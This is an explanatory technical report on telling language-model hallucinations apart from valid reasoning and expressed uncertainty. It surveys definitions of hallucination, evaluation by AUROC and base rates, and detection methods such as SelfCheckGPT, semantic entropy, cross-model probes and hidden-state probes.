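# Distinguishing hallucination, reasoning and expressed uncertainty in language-model outputs

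## What are hallucination, valid reasoning and expressed uncertainty?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A hallucination is, roughly, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as if it were known. Reasoning is valid when every step follows from what precedes it. Expressed uncertainty is any sign of doubt in the output, whether a hedge such as "I think", a stated probability, or an abstention (declining to answer for lack of knowledge). Readers can't reliably tell these apart by style, because models write invented facts as fluently as real ones.

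### Three separate questions

The drug sotorasib treats some lung cancers by blocking a protein called KRAS when the protein carries a mutation named G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked what sotorasib acts on and, under identical instructions, sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Here are four outputs that a model might produce for this question.

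| Output | True? | Does the conclusion follow? | Any doubt expressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12C." | Yes | No reasoning shown | No |
| "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D." | No | No reasoning shown | No |
| "I'm not certain, but it may be KRAS G12D." | No | No reasoning shown | Yes |
| "Sotorasib was the first approved drug to block KRAS. The first drug against a protein always targets its commonest mutation. The commonest KRAS mutation in cancer is G12D. So sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D." | No | Yes | No |

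The logic of the last output is valid, but one of its premises, the rule about first drugs, is invented. A checker that looked only at the logic would miss the error.

Each column of the table covers a different question. One is whether the statement is true or, if the model was working from a document, whether the document supports it. The question about reasoning has two parts, whether the conclusion follows from the steps and whether the steps actually produced it. A model might choose G12D first and then write an argument to fit. The last question is whether the stated confidence matches the model's reliability, which can't be judged from a single answer. Saying "I'm 90% sure" and being wrong is good behaviour if nine in ten such answers are right.

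An output can have any combination of hallucination, invalid reasoning and poorly expressed uncertainty. For example, "Sotorasib treats lung cancer, and smoking causes lung cancer, so sotorasib blocks KRAS G12C" is true and unhedged, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Adding "possibly" before the correct answer leaves it true but makes it needlessly doubtful.

In practice, language models often state false answers without hedging and sometimes hedge true ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its key referent missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so a hedge was some evidence of error, but over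 a third of the hedged answers were right. The exact rates will not transfer to ordinary use, because half the prompts were deliberately incomplete and the raters counted answers containing "likely" or "generally" as unhedged.

A model can also give a correct answer without correct reasons for it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidate answers and separately answered two probe questions, one about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and one about the fact that confirms the right one. For one DeepSeek configuration, only 62.15% of the correct choices came with correct answers to both probes. Some of the other correct choices probably came from shortcuts that happened to lead to the right answer. The same configuration's average reported confidence was nearly identical for correct and hallucinated answers.

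Human readers can sort errors roughly along these lines. Two annotators in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) labelled each error as a knowledge gap, hallucinated knowledge or a reasoning failure, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). Their scheme allows only one label per error, so no label clearly fits an answer that hedges, invents a fact and then reasons incorrectly from it. The "knowledge gap" label also covers both missing information and explicit hedging between alternatives.

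### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception with no external stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) says the term was borrowed because hallucinated text appears to be based on a real context, much as a psychological hallucination feels real.

Researchers on language systems first used "hallucination" for a defect in machine translation, where the term did not depend on factual truth. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a German sentence about the rigour of inspections, for which a system's translation included "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The English is fluent but unrelated to the German. An earlier definition, which they take from Lee and colleagues (2018), counts a hallucination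 when a slight change to the source sentence drastically changes the translation.

Work on summarisation used support, rather than stability, as the test for hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted any part of a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. For example, one system summarised a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London and dated the election to 2016. The year was right, but it counted as a hallucination because the article did not mention it. The paper called such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and used "intrinsic" for those that garble material the document does contain. Annotators read summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations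 were also factually wrong, which may help to explain how easily the field later moved from defining hallucination as unsupported text to defining it as false text.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the term's meaning changed. Once models answered questions without a supplied document, researchers compared their answers with world knowledge instead of a source, and "hallucination" came to mean fluent factual error. The same answer can be a hallucination in one sense and correct in the other. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude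 that researchers must specify what a test treats as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Without those details, a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% has no definite meaning.

The term "hallucination" came to cover more kinds of error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, include output that strays from the user's input or contradicts the model's own earlier text. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model answering 50 when asked for 5+5x5. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a model that correctly works out that Nick has three apples left, then writes that he has six and adds two more. It would be odd to describe that mistake as making up a fact about the world. OATML, the Oxford group behind the sotorasib example, writes in its blog post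 *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the term "has expanded to include almost every kind of being wrong". Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use of the term.

More recently, some researchers have narrowed "hallucination" to mean confident error. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. If every error counts as a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by abstaining whenever it might be wrong, which also discards many correct answers. Under the narrower definition, the model can instead answer and say that it is unsure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make the same distinction, which they found in only 35% of the papers they audited.

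One objection to this definition is that a false claim stops being a hallucination as soon as the model puts "I think" in front of it, so a model that hedged every sentence would never hallucinate. Yona and colleagues accept that uniform hedging is uninformative, and ask that each hedge reflect the model's confidence in that particular answer. A low hallucination rate in this narrow sense therefore means little until someone has also checked whether the hedges match the model's confidence.

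From here on, *hallucination* means a false or unsupported statement presented as if it were known. This definition keeps the test of whether a source, where one exists, supports the statement, and adds the requirement that the statement be made with confidence. A wrong sum stated without hedging still counts as a hallucination. The faulty step that led to it is a separate reasoning error, and one output can contain both.

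### Two words with conflicting uses

*Confabulation* has at least three meanings in this literature. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed it as a replacement for "hallucination". They point out that in psychiatry, hallucinating involves perceiving, which language models do not do, whereas confabulating means producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect. Farquhar and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. Kim and colleagues use it for a confident error that no tested rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects.

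The last two senses are close to opposites. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate confabulation with an answer that flips between G12C and G12D. Kim and colleagues would class this as a "semantic illusion", because the right answer turns up on some runs. Below, *confabulation* has Farquhar and colleagues' sense, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample. A *self-consistent error* is the same wrong answer in every sample drawn from one prompt. A *persistent error* is what Kim and colleagues call confabulation.

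*Faithfulness* is also ambiguous. In the spring of 2020, two papers used it for unrelated properties. Maynez and colleagues call a summary faithful if the source document supports it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who believes the reasons a program gives for predicting that a defendant will reoffend, when those are not the real reasons.

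*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful" in a third sense. Its "faithful calibration" means that the confidence a model's words convey matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Internal confidence here is usually defined by consistency across runs, so it is low if the model would probably give a conflicting answer on another run. To keep the three senses apart, this report uses *groundedness* for support in a source, *reasoning faithfulness* for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and *faithful calibration* for the match between words and internal confidence.

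### Tokens, sampling and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *s*, given a prompt *x*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

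These are probabilities of wordings, and they don't directly measure truth. "Paris" and "It's Paris" make the same claim, but the probability is split between them, so a model may give each phrasing a low probability and still name Paris nearly every time.

Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is usually a random draw, called sampling, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The draw uses a random-number generator, and the number that starts the generator is called the random seed. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to "C", 0.3 to "D" and 0.1 to "V" after "KRAS G12". At temperature 1, "D" is drawn about three times in ten. At temperature 0.5, the three probabilities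 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer is G12C.

Sampling settings limit what an experiment can reveal. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 to see how much the answers disagreed. Sadi and colleagues collected one answer per prompt at temperature 0, so their data cannot show which confident errors were confabulations and which were self-consistent.

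To predict the next token, the model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state for each token, a long vector of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the output, such as whether the answer is correct. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services often withhold. The service that Sadi and colleagues used did not even return token probabilities.

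A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, and every later token depends on them. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, but they do not necessarily do so, because the hidden states may already make one answer more likely before the model writes the first step.

### AUROC, and what happens when errors are rare

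Most methods for finding errors score each answer, with higher scores for more suspect answers. Researchers usually judge the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores above a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate errors from correct answers give 1.

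Say a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The error at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers, and the error at 0.4 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' data detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

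AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It also does not depend on how common errors are. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure partly because hallucination rates ranged from 44.1% to 76.5% across the five models it covers. AUROC makes sense for comparing detectors, but it is much less helpful to a person who has to decide what to do about a flag.

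To use a detector, someone has to choose a threshold above which it flags an answer. Take a threshold that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, which is high by current standards. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
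|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The detector is the same in every row. With a detection rate *d*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a share of errors *b*, the share of flags that are right is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

When 2% of answers are wrong (*b* = 2%), a flag is as likely to be right as wrong only if the detector's flag rate is 49 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

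Both ends of the table occur in practice. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of one set of commonsense questions and 93% of a set of deliberately misleading ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, has a realistic case near the bottom of the table. If 2% of references are bad, which is a rough estimate, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. That implies GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. Two DeepSeek models that flagged references more readily caught at least 89% of the bad ones, but fewer than 3% of their flags were correct.

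When errors are common, a system that withholds every flagged answer can lose many correct answers to false alarms. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with a confidence signal whose AUROC is 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the system had to discard 52% of the correct answers. It would still discard about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. By their reading of the literature, detectors on realistic factual questions mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85.

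## Does disagreement between repeated answers reveal an invented one?

A model usually repeats a fact it has learned each time it is asked, while a detail it invents often changes from one answer to the next. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers can therefore reveal inventions. This method needs no reference text, and some versions need no access to the model's internals. It catches many invented details but misses any wrong answer that the model gives every time.

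### Checking a passage against its own alternatives

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi probably appears so often in training text that a model puts most of its probability on "footballer". For John Smith, the model spreads the probability over many occupations, so repeated samples give him different jobs.

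SelfCheckGPT starts from a passage a model has written, draws 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1, and scores each sentence of the original by how well the new passages support it. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare them. In the most accurate, a language model judges whether each new passage supports the sentence, and the score is the average over the 20 passages, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1. If 14 of them fail to support a sentence about someone's birthplace, that sentence scores 0.7. The method that needs the least computation only counts words, and flags a sentence containing a word that rarely appears in the other passages.

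For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be wholly or partly false. The paper scores detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 73, the percentage of false sentences. Asking a language model to compare the passages scored 93.4. The best measure taken from GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5, and word counting scored 85.6.

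Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. The correlation was 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so a model's own samples are a useful but imperfect substitute for a reference.

### How semantic entropy works

SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences, whereas semantic entropy scores a question by measuring how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps.

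1. **Sampling.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It also answers once at temperature 0.1, and this extra answer is the one that the researchers mark right or wrong.
2. **Clustering.** Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. The researchers ask GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in both directions. They include the question, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, whereas in reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence.
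3. **Entropy.** If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls in cluster *i*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose that ten answers to the sotorasib question split into five for G12C, three for G12D and two for G12V. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree give 0, however differently the model words them. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30.

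The score of 1.03 applies to the question as a whole, so it counts against the marked answer whether that answer is G12C or G12D. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will therefore look suspect even when it is right.

Counting answers in this way gives the "discrete" version, which works even when a service doesn't provide token probabilities. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Because every extra token makes a sentence less probable, the standard version uses the average log-probability per token, though Farquhar and colleagues say this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

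They tested six models from 2023: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each model answered five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Across the 30 pairs of model and question set, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790. Naive entropy, which counts every wording as a different answer without clustering, averaged 0.691. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true, averaged 0.698.

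The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including those a model gave consistently, so the average of 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations alone. Performance also varies widely between kinds of question. In a later test, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for Falcon-7B-Instruct ranging from 0.67 on general knowledge to 0.83 on biomedicine, with a mean of 0.74 over the same five question sets. The discrete version came within 0.02 of the standard one on all five.

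### Which answers mean the same thing?

Semantic entropy is only as reliable as its clustering of answers. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered "1 October 1998" when asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its other samples gave the same date and others said only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate clusters and semantic entropy predicted a confabulation. This was a false alarm, since the reference answer was 1998, and naive entropy classified the case correctly.

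Looser clustering would have avoided that mistake, but it could also merge answers that conflict, such as 1 October and 1 November. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists Kernel Language Entropy among the successors to semantic entropy. This method uses degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing clusters, so an answer with the full date and one with only the year can count as partly agreeing.

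Long texts are harder to compare because two versions can differ without contradicting each other. If a model rewrites one sentence of a biography, the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one described a career. Farquhar and colleagues broke each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three times. The researchers computed the entropy over those three answers plus the original claim, then averaged over the questions for that claim. With four answers, the discrete entropy can take only five values, so a single question gives a coarse score.

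They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The method had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) adapted to long text. P(True) did slightly better on one measure, the accuracy of the claims left after discarding the fifth that each method rated most suspect. With only 150 claims, this small difference could easily be chance.

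### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address consistent errors, such as a common misconception learned in training. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly the method detects such errors. For each question that a model answered wrongly, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They labelled the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then tested how well detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. Semantic entropy used ten samples in these tests.

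Here are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The pattern held for all four models, on both science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

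A score near 0.5 is almost guaranteed here because the labels select errors on which the samples agree, and semantic entropy measures that agreement. The score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary slightly between samples and so look more suspicious than errors that never vary. The experiment also shows that self-consistent errors are harder to find for every method in the table, including detectors that do not compare samples.

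The line between the two kinds of error depends on how the answers are sampled. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it in all 15 samples. The temperature of 0.5 also produces less variety than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used. Some of the errors labelled self-consistent would therefore show disagreement with more samples or a higher temperature.

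How much this matters depends on how common self-consistent errors are. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the errors, provided each is measured against the same correct answers. With the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.80 if a fifth of errors were self-consistent, and about 0.67 if half were.

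Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but comparing samples could reveal a smaller share of them. All nine are open-weight models from 2024, and the trend may not continue in today's much more capable systems.

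### Consulting a second model

Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. On the other 90.4%, the Llama model may have answered correctly, made a different error or varied its answers. The low overlap suggests that a second model could expose many errors that the first one repeats.

Tan and colleagues' "cross-model probe" feeds the question and the first model's answer into a second model, called the verifier. A probe on the verifier's hidden state scores how likely the answer is to be wrong. The method then combines this score with the score from a probe on the original model:

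score = (1 − λ) × original model's score + λ × verifier's score.

The weight λ is whichever value works best on a separate set of labelled answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across the four models, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different datasets, which is closer to real use.

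Some of the gain may come from the verifier's greater knowledge, but that can't explain all of it. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a Llama-3.1-70B verifier alone scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best value of λ was 1, which ignores the original model. But a small Llama-3.2-3B verifier scored 0.813 alone, slightly worse than the original model's probe, and combining the two raised the score to 0.845, apparently because the two models provided different evidence about the same answers.

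The verifier processes the answer without generating any text, so the extra computation is modest. Other researchers have compared sampled answers from two models, which Tan and colleagues say takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question. However, the cross-model probe needs labelled answers for training and access to the hidden states of both models.

### Cost and cheaper estimates

Sampling takes a lot of computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that accept images as well as text, reports that semantic entropy takes 11 times as much computation as a single answer when it uses ten samples, and six times as much when it uses five. Clustering the answers adds more. If each new answer is compared with one member of each existing cluster, ten answers need 18 entailment judgements when they all agree and 90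 when they all differ. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that gathering evidence, such as extra samples, often accounts for most of the computation a detector needs.

The wait can increase by much less than those multiples, because a graphics processor can generate several samples at once. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model took 31 seconds for one answer and 43 seconds for that answer plus its extra samples.

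Taking fewer samples saves money but makes the discrete estimate less reliable. One answer always gives an entropy of zero, and so do two answers that agree. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, deal with this by starting from a prior belief about how the model's probability is divided among possible meanings and updating it after each answer. Suppose an answer could have three possible meanings, and every division of probability among them is equally plausible at the start. The expected entropy is 0.83 nats after one answer and 0.47 after ten answers that agree. The discrete estimate is zero in both cases, although ten agreeing answers are much better evidence of certainty than one.

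Ciosek and colleagues also use token probabilities to set limits on the entropy. If the model gave the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.9, all other meanings share at most 0.1, so a single answer can show that the entropy is low. The method keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. They matched the AUROC of the original estimators with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten.

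Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, generate only two answers. They take the model's most probable answer, then make the model answer again while blocking any wording that resembles the first answer. When asked for the capital of France, their example model keeps returning to Paris, at one point as "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". When asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switches from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. A classifier uses the number and probability of the rejected words, among other features, to predict whether the first answer is wrong. This takes less computation than drawing many samples, but it needs token probabilities and a labelled set of questions. Since it too measures how stable the model's answer is, it would probably have difficulty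 detecting self-consistent errors.

Other methods reduce the computation needed to compare answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* replaces the entailment judgements with embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Once trained, a semantic entropy probe predicts the entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, without repeated sampling.

### Results on reasoning models

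Sampling methods have had mixed results on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Semantic entropy with ten samples had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.73, and SelfCheckGPT between 0.50 and 0.59. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step made hallucinations less frequent but also weakened the signals that detectors rely on.

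A method can score low even when the samples disagree. Wang and colleagues drew five extra answers per question from several reasoning models. On a set of real Google queries, semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.54 for the five models on which they could compute it. SINdex, which clusters answers by their embeddings, scored between 0.65 and 0.73 for the same models. Disagreement between the answers therefore still carried information about errors that semantic entropy did not capture. The cause may be the BSkyB problem on a larger scale, since longer answers contain more incidental details and are less likely to entail each other in both directions.

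Grading may also have contributed, because both tests count a failure to answer as a hallucination. A model that says "I don't know" every time is consistent, so a detector that looks for disagreement would miss these cases. Such answers are not hallucinations in the sense used here.

Comparing final answers has worked much better on some mathematical problems. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) measured the entropy of final answers to a set called Math-Synth. The AUROC was 0.99 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.90 for DeepSeek R1, and between 0.95 and 0.995 for three other models. Measuring the distance between embeddings was much less dependable, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.93. Mathematical answers are usually easy to match, whereas embeddings can place different numbers close together. But comparing answers does not always work on mathematics. On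 MATH-500, a set of harder problems, semantic entropy scored only 0.56 and 0.44 for the two smaller models that Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested.

Agreement on the final answer can also hide disagreement about how to reach it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three of four answers name New York City, but the chains of thought behind them differ and contain unsupported claims. Their detector, RACE, therefore compares the main reasoning steps as well as the answers. On questions that require combining several facts, RACE scored between 0.77 and 0.81 across six reasoning models, against 0.74 to 0.78 for SINdex. In tests by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, RACE's scores varied far more, from 0.50 to 0.87. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* cautions that detectors of this kind may score highly by picking up clues in the final answer rather than by assessing the reasoning.

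## Do a model's internal activations reveal an invented answer?

Comparing repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but in Tan and colleagues' tests, a probe on the model's hidden states separated many such errors from correct answers. Hidden states are part of a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, and a trained probe can read them with very little compute. Probes find many invented answers, but they do much worse on errors that come from something the model has learned. Flawed tests have also inflated some of the reported scores for internal detectors.

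### How to build a probe

Researchers build a probe in four steps.

1. They collect statements or answers and label each one right or wrong.
2. They run each text through the model and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
3. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
4. They test the classifier on new examples, ideally from a topic or task that the training examples did not cover.

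The simplest classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 weights, which is enough to fit coincidental patterns in the training set, such as which topics the model is weak on. The fourth step guards against this.

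Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a probe called SAPLMA using 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They trained the probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

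Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which used a model's hidden states to judge whether sentences were true, averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give about 50%. For OPT-6.7b the 20th layer worked best, and the last layer gave only 64%, perhaps because it mostly serves to predict the next token. Accuracy also varied by topic, from 81% on cities to 61% on animals. The same classifier trained on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the sentences, after showing it a few labelled examples, also gave 54%. The hidden states of this fairly weak model therefore contained information about truth that was missing from its answers.

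A model may write a statement that its own activations mark as false because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, it commits to each token before generating the rest of the sentence. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", an early version of GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Pluto is one of the two largest dwarf planets, but few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest". The error may become detectable only once the sentence is complete.

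These accuracy figures come from sentences the researchers supplied. Recognising a false sentence while reading is a slightly different task from detecting an invented one while writing, and the difference matters in later tests.

### Training on disagreement instead of correctness

Labelling answers right or wrong requires an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid needing one by training a probe to predict semantic entropy instead. For each question, they record a hidden state from the model's most probable answer and compute the semantic entropy of ten more answers. They then use a cut-off to split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, and train a logistic regression to predict a question's group from the hidden state.

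The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well with the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a system could abstain before the model writes any of its answer.

On biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B scored very well even at early layers, but Kossen and colleagues suspect that it was simply recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers and so tend to have low entropy. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the probes follow the model's uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

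Semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes detected wrong answers about equally well on the kinds of question they were trained on. On a dataset left out of training, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.08 to 0.11 higher in AUROC for three small models and 0.02 to 0.08 higher for larger ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states encode its uncertainty more directly than whether its answers match an outside answer key, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself. An accuracy probe may instead learn which subjects the model is bad at, which is little help on new subjects.

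On these new datasets, the probes still scored below semantic entropy computed from real samples. The probes were trained on a signal that is low for self-consistent errors, so they will probably miss many of those errors too.

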